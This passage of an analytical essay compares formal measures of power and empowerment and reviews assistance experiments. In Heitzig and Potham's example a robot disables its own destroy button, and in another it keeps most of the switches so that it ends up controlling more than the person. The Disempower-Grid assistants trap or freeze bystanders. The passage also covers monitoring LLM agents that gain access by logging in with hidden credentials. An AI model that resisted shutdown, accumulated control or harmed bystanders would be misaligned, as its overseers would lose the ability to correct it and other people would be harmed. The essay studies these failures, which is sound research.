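Changing how heavily a measure weights noise can't make it sensitive to stakes. Someone who chooses between tea and coffee has 1 bit of empowerment, as does someone who chooses whether to open a dam above a town. Belikov's agent with its useless switch is another example of this problem.

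The rival measures don't by themselves distinguish the stakes of controlling a dam from those of choosing a drink. With identically distributed rewards, both people have a POWER of 0.667. With one goal for each outcome, both have a goal-attainment power of 1 bit, and Heitzig and Potham require all goals to count equally. But the rival measures can be adjusted to include the stakes. If rewards range from 0 to 100 for the dam and from 0 to 1 for the drink, the choice adds 16.7 to the average reward for the dam but only 0.17 for the drink. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could replace their plain sum with an average that gives likelier goals more weight. In both cases, someone has to judge what matters, which Klyubin and colleagues hoped to avoid by using a universal measure.

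A defender of empowerment can reply that many stakes later affect people's options. If the person at the dam lives in the town, opening it would destroy much of what they could otherwise do, and an agent that prefers states of high empowerment would keep it shut. Cannell makes a similar point about death, which reduces empowerment to zero. This reply covers much of what people value, but it leaves out harm that doesn't reduce anyone's options, such as pain, and harm to people whose options the measure doesn't include.

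Heitzig and Potham also say that they did not investigate a person's ability to influence what other people can attain. Much of what people ordinarily call power is this kind of influence, and none of the three measures distinguishes it from power over things.

### People who don't know which lever to pull

Capacity describes an agent that knows its channel, and the person facing 100 unlabelled switches does not. In Cannell's more extreme example, anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain fairly short strings of characters. A simple calculation of capacity treats that money as being as available to them as the money in their bank account, even though no one can work out the strings in practice.

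Turner and colleagues point out that POWER has the same fault. At least one policy buys the right lottery ticket, so POWER counts the prize as attainable, even though an ordinary ticket buyer can't win at will. They describe an agent with an astronomical number of actions. In one place, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In a second place, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 in the first place and 3/4 in the second. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice the second place gives it only one option.

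Their remedy is to replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. The agent's POWER at the starting point is then 0.5 when it knows nothing, 0.75 when it can reach the three easy final states, and 0.83 when it can reach all five. Learning therefore increases an agent's power even if nothing else in the world changes.

Heitzig and Potham include such limits from the start, because C(g) depends on a model of how the person would actually behave when pursuing the goal. In one of their examples, a robot decides how many options to put on a menu. Each option leads to a different outcome, but the person makes mistakes, and is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. The best number of options is

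k = (e^β − 1)/(z − 1)

If e^β is 10 and z is 2, this is nine. They contrast this with a robot that maximises empowerment, which would offer as many options as it could.

The contrast between Heitzig and Potham's measure and channel capacity depends on where the channel begins. They compare their measure with the capacity from the person's actions to the outcomes, which ignores mistakes in choosing an action. If the channel instead begins at the person's intention, it includes those mistakes, and its capacity, like their measure, peaks at a menu of moderate size.

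| Options | Chance of getting the intended one | Capacity from action | Capacity from intention | Goal-attainment power, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 67% | 2.58 | 0.89 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 56% | 3.17 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 9% | 6.64 | 0.18 | −0.25 |

Capacity from intention peaks at six options, even without a preference for reliability. Goal-attainment power peaks only if such a preference is included; at z = 1, it keeps rising towards 3.32 bits as options are added, even though the person makes just as many mistakes.

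The same change helps with another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, in which a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and a robot can ask for confirmation before it acts. If the person repeats the process whenever the confirmation doesn't match, and each step of delay is discounted by 1%, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 without confirmation and 0.964 with one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay reduces it by more than the remaining mistakes do. Asking once also raises the capacity from intention to result from 0.53 to 0.91 bits, so a robot maximising empowerment would have a reason to ask, contrary to what Heitzig and Potham say. But capacity at a fixed horizon doesn't penalise delay, so a robot that maximised it would keep asking for as long as the horizon allowed.

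Ordinary empowerment depends only on the world's dynamics and the agent's sensors, but capacity from intention also requires a model of the person, including what they know and how often they make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's measure needs the same kind of model. An error in such a model could make a person appear much more or less powerful than they are.

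## Experiments that use empowerment to stand for power

If empowerment measures power, it should rise when someone gains the means to do more and fall when someone else takes those means away. Researchers have tested this with assistants that try to raise a person's empowerment and with AI agents that work through text. The same tests could show whether the second entropy, H(S'|A), contributes anything, but only if a study reported the two entropies separately or compared empowerment with outcome entropy alone in a world where chance or other people produce some of the variety.

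### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants can still try to leave them with more options. Salge and Polani discussed this idea in their 2017 paper *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, whose title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for keeping robots safe and obedient. Heitzig and Potham describe the proposal as maximising the channel capacity from one person's actions to the resulting states. Researchers who built working assistants replaced channel capacity with quantities that are easier to compute.

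In *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) say they believe their method was the first to use empowerment successfully with real people. Their assistant makes it easier for people to reach a goal themselves instead of taking them there. It helped without any information about what people wanted, but couldn't outperform an assistant that knew the goal.

Their measure was a proxy. As Heitzig and Potham describe it, the assistant raises the variance of the final states a person would reach by acting at random. The proxy has no term for H(S'|A). In the Gaussian channel with P = 15 and N = 1, the outcome has a variance of 16 and empowerment is 2 bits. If the floor becomes slippery and N rises to 10, the variance rises to 25 while empowerment falls to 0.66 bits, so an assistant that tried to raise variance would have no reason to dry the floor.

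Variance isn't the same as outcome entropy either, because it increases with the distance between outcomes. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a ten-metre line has a variance of 25 and 1 bit of outcome entropy. Someone who can also stop at every metre in between has a variance of 10 and 3.46 bits. The results with users therefore suggest that giving people more room helps them, but provide little evidence about whether room is better measured with the second term than without it.

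Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) returned to mutual information in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They estimate it by contrastive learning so that the method can handle high-dimensional tasks. The estimate is of the information a person's actions carry under the person's current behaviour, so both entropies enter only through their difference.

This form can also reward an assistant for taking away what a person wants. Suppose a machine serves five drinks and someone always chooses tea, the only one they want. Their achieved information is 0 bits, although the machine's capacity is 2.32 bits. If the assistant removes the tea and the person starts choosing evenly among the other four drinks, the assistant earns a reward because achieved information rises to 2 bits, even though capacity falls to 2 bits.

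*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write, including code. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant on text that people wrote on their own. At each point in the text, a language model estimates the probability of each of the person's next words, and Empower picks the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.77 after three words and 0.23 after four. The assistant would learn to write the first three words and leave the fourth to the person.

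Under certain assumptions, this procedure computes an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of the continuation, probably because mutual information can't exceed the outcome entropy, H(S'). Text that an outsider could have predicted therefore gives the writer little to decide. Typing adds almost no noise, so H(S'|A) is close to zero and H(S') alone is enough.

But a predictable line can still matter. If nine in ten programmers would make a certain folder public, the word "public" has only 0.15 bits of surprise, and the assistant may well write it for the tenth, who wanted the folder kept private.

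### One person's gain, another's loss

Myers and colleagues warn that designers have to decide whom to empower, and that changing one sign in the objective would produce an agent that minimises a person's empowerment. An assistant can also reduce someone's empowerment by accident.

Suppose two colleagues each have a switch for a shared lamp, and at any moment the lamp responds to one of the two switches at random. Each colleague gets the setting they chose 75% of the time, and has 0.19 bits of empowerment, if the other sets their switch at random. An assistant working for the first colleague then rewires the lamp to respond only to that colleague's switch. The first colleague's empowerment rises to 1 bit and the second's falls to zero.

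This loss doesn't appear in the first colleague's channel, which runs from that person's actions to that person's outcomes and includes the second colleague's choices only as noise. Measured by that channel, the assistant has simply made the lamp more reliable. Outcome entropy is unchanged for both people, because the lamp is still on half the time. The gain and the loss appear only in the second term, calculated separately for each person.

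Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, looked for such losses in a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability. They trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to help with the goal it inferred the user had. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

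| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, user's empowerment as objective | Layouts with disempowerment, user's inferred goal as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment as disempowerment, however small. An assistant that raised or lowered it at random would disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts, so most of these rates are weak evidence of a systematic effect. The layouts also made harm more likely, since the generator put boxes next to the user and away from the bystander's shortest path. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence, and comparing it with the 27% rate on the same layouts shows that the harm depends on the assistant's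 objective.

The assistants caused harm in several ways. One, which could push boxes but not pull them, stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander shut in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-driven assistant seldom froze the bystander because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. But that assumption can't protect bystanders in general. In the lamp example, the calculation also treats the other person as random, and removing that person's influence raises the user's empowerment. A likelier reason is that bystanders in the grid had little effect on where the user ended up.

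The published algorithm estimates a narrow form of empowerment. It tries each first move equally often, lets everyone move at random for two more steps, and records the person's final position. On the unbounded grid with five moves, H(S') would be 4.25 bits and H(S'|A) 3.54 bits, so the estimate would be 0.71 bits, compared with a three-step capacity of 4.64 bits. Most of the difference arises because the algorithm treats the person's own second and third moves as noise. The assistant also moves at random in these trial runs, so its habit of blocking someone lowers the estimate only through the positions it has already produced.

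Yang and colleagues argue that measures of which states remain reachable would miss some disempowerment, since a place can stay reachable while other people decide whether someone gets there. The lamp supports this argument, but their grid doesn't test it, because nobody can push or carry the bystander, so a bystander behind a box loses both reachable cells and influence. They don't report the two entropies separately or compare their measure with a count of reachable cells, which might have worked equally well in this grid.

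To reduce the harm, they tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. They tested this in 110 other layouts where a person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant was rewarded for the sum, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest. Bystanders reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs less often.

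Maximising a plain sum of people's empowerment can still sacrifice one person's empowerment to increase another's. In the lamp example, the rewiring raises the total from 0.38 to 1 bit, so an assistant that maximised the sum would choose it. The assistant also needs information about what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder to get as more people share the space.

### A robot that pursues attainable goals

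Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that protects those who have little. In the simplest form, the robot adds up 2^−W over everyone, where W is a person's goal-attainment power in bits, and prefers a lower total. Two people with 1 bit each give a total of 1. If one loses that bit and the other rises to 5 bits, the total is 1.03, which is worse. The total would stay above 1 however much the second person gained, so no gain could make up for taking away the first person's last choice between two options.

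The 2025 version of their work tested the objective in a small simulated grid with one robot and one person. A locked door kept the person from a green square, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know that the person wanted the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would behave when pursuing each goal, then which of its own actions raised the person's power. In all five training runs, it collected the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

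This is a reasonable check that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions. It isn't evidence for goal-attainment power over other measures, because opening a door also increases the number of cells the person can reach and, over a long enough horizon, their empowerment. Heitzig and Potham report no comparison with a robot that maximised empowerment or outcome entropy.

An experiment in which a robot opens one of two doors for a person could distinguish the three measures. The first door gives the person a choice between two certain outcomes, and the second gives a choice between the two coin tosses described earlier. A robot that maximised outcome entropy would open the second door, one that maximised empowerment would be indifferent, and one that maximised goal-attainment power with a reliability preference of 2 would open the first.

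Heitzig and Potham also worked out by hand what the robot would do in several imagined situations. In one, it opens boxes of switches. Fewer than half of the switches have labels a person can read. The robot hands those over, keeps the rest and opens the next box, because this is the fastest way to increase the person's power. The robot ends up controlling more than the person. As with the bystander, an objective that rewards one party's power can fail to count a change in another party's power.

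In another situation, the robot decides whether a person may pause or destroy it. With the robot's help, the person can reach an effective 100 goals, and at each step there is a 1% chance that they will use either button if it works. The robot normally enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If the chance of the person using the destroy button drops to 0.1%, the robot enables that button only when the person could attain at least about 92 goals without the robot. A measure can therefore describe a person's power sensibly and still give a machine a reason to resist being switched off permanently. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to a companion paper.

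### Agents that act through text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the power of the AI agent itself. Their agents are language models that read a description of a situation, write an action and then read the result. Because different texts can describe the same outcome, their method, EELMA, first passes each text through an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It then trains two more networks to distinguish a state that followed some steps later from states taken from other runs.

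EELMA does this matching once with the agent's action and once without it, and subtracts one score from the other. After enough training, the difference approximates

log2 p(s'|s,a) − log2 p(s'|s)

Decoys from other runs can cause the error Belikov warned about, but the subtraction should remove it. EELMA estimates I(S,A;S') and I(S;S'), and by the chain rule their difference is I(A;S'|S). EELMA's measure therefore has two components, but neither is H(S') or H(S'|A).

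Song and colleagues checked EELMA's estimates against direct counts in small grids and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, and the two agreed closely. When they described the same positions in varied wording, the typical error of direct counting was 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, while EELMA's was 0.05 and 0.13. Direct counting treats each new wording as a new outcome, so with few samples the action can appear to have produced the wording.

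Like the estimates of Myers and colleagues, EELMA measures the influence an agent achieves. Agents in the grid had 0.19 bits of influence when they wrote out their reasoning before acting and 0.01 bits when they didn't. Channel capacity would have been the same in both cases, because the grid hadn't changed. Song and colleagues also calculated capacity and found that agents fell further short of it when there were more boxes or disks. The comparison measures how much of its available power an agent uses.

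Song and colleagues adapt a result from Myers and colleagues to argue that empowerment sets a lower limit on an agent's average reward. The argument assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it favours actions with higher expected reward. They tested the connection on WebArena, a set of realistic websites, with three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Estimated empowerment correlated with reward on three of the four sites, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but showed no clear relationship on the fourth, a shopping site. They suggest that the shopping tasks depended on reasoning about prices, and that influence over the website doesn't help with this.

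Each correlation compares only three models, and two unrelated rankings of three models match exactly one time in six. The experiment's design may also explain part of the correlation. If an agent always makes the same best move from a given state, its actions there carry no information about the outcome. But the agents had different goals in different runs, so a capable agent acted differently from the same state and ended up in different places, which raises both its reward and its estimated empowerment.

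Differing goals can even create information without influence, as the dealer's cards did for Belikov's waving robot. Suppose an agent is told to visit either the left room or the right room. Whenever it is going left, it first presses a button that does nothing. If the recorded state leaves out the instructions, the button press carries 1 bit of information about where the agent will be later.

The correlations with reward don't show whether subtracting the second term helped, since an agent that gets more done may also see more varied pages. The most direct test would compare empowerment with the variety of later states from the same starting state. Counting the different states an agent visits is less direct, because it measures variety over a whole run. Song and colleagues caution that more options don't always mean more power, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a negotiation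 than several poor ones.

In their last experiment, they changed one of the websites so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could reach the administration pages. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.37 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.13. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.21 and −0.15 bits, while for usernames the difference wasn't statistically significant. Song and colleagues conclude that the measure could help people monitor agents for unexpected gains in access without a list of dangerous actions prepared in advance.

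The score for a single action is an estimate of d(a), which measures how far the action's outcomes depart from what usually follows. The exact value can't be negative, so the negative averages must come from estimation error or chance in the sample. A high d(a) means the outcome is unusual, which may or may not be a gain in access. If three quarters of attempts are valid and let the agent in, and the rest leave it outside permanently, the valid attempts score 0.42 bits and the failures 2 bits. In the experiment, the failures scored low, perhaps because agents tried again and often got in later. A monitor could detect a gain in access more directly by comparing the empowerment of the pages before and after the login, since those values describe what the agent can do next.
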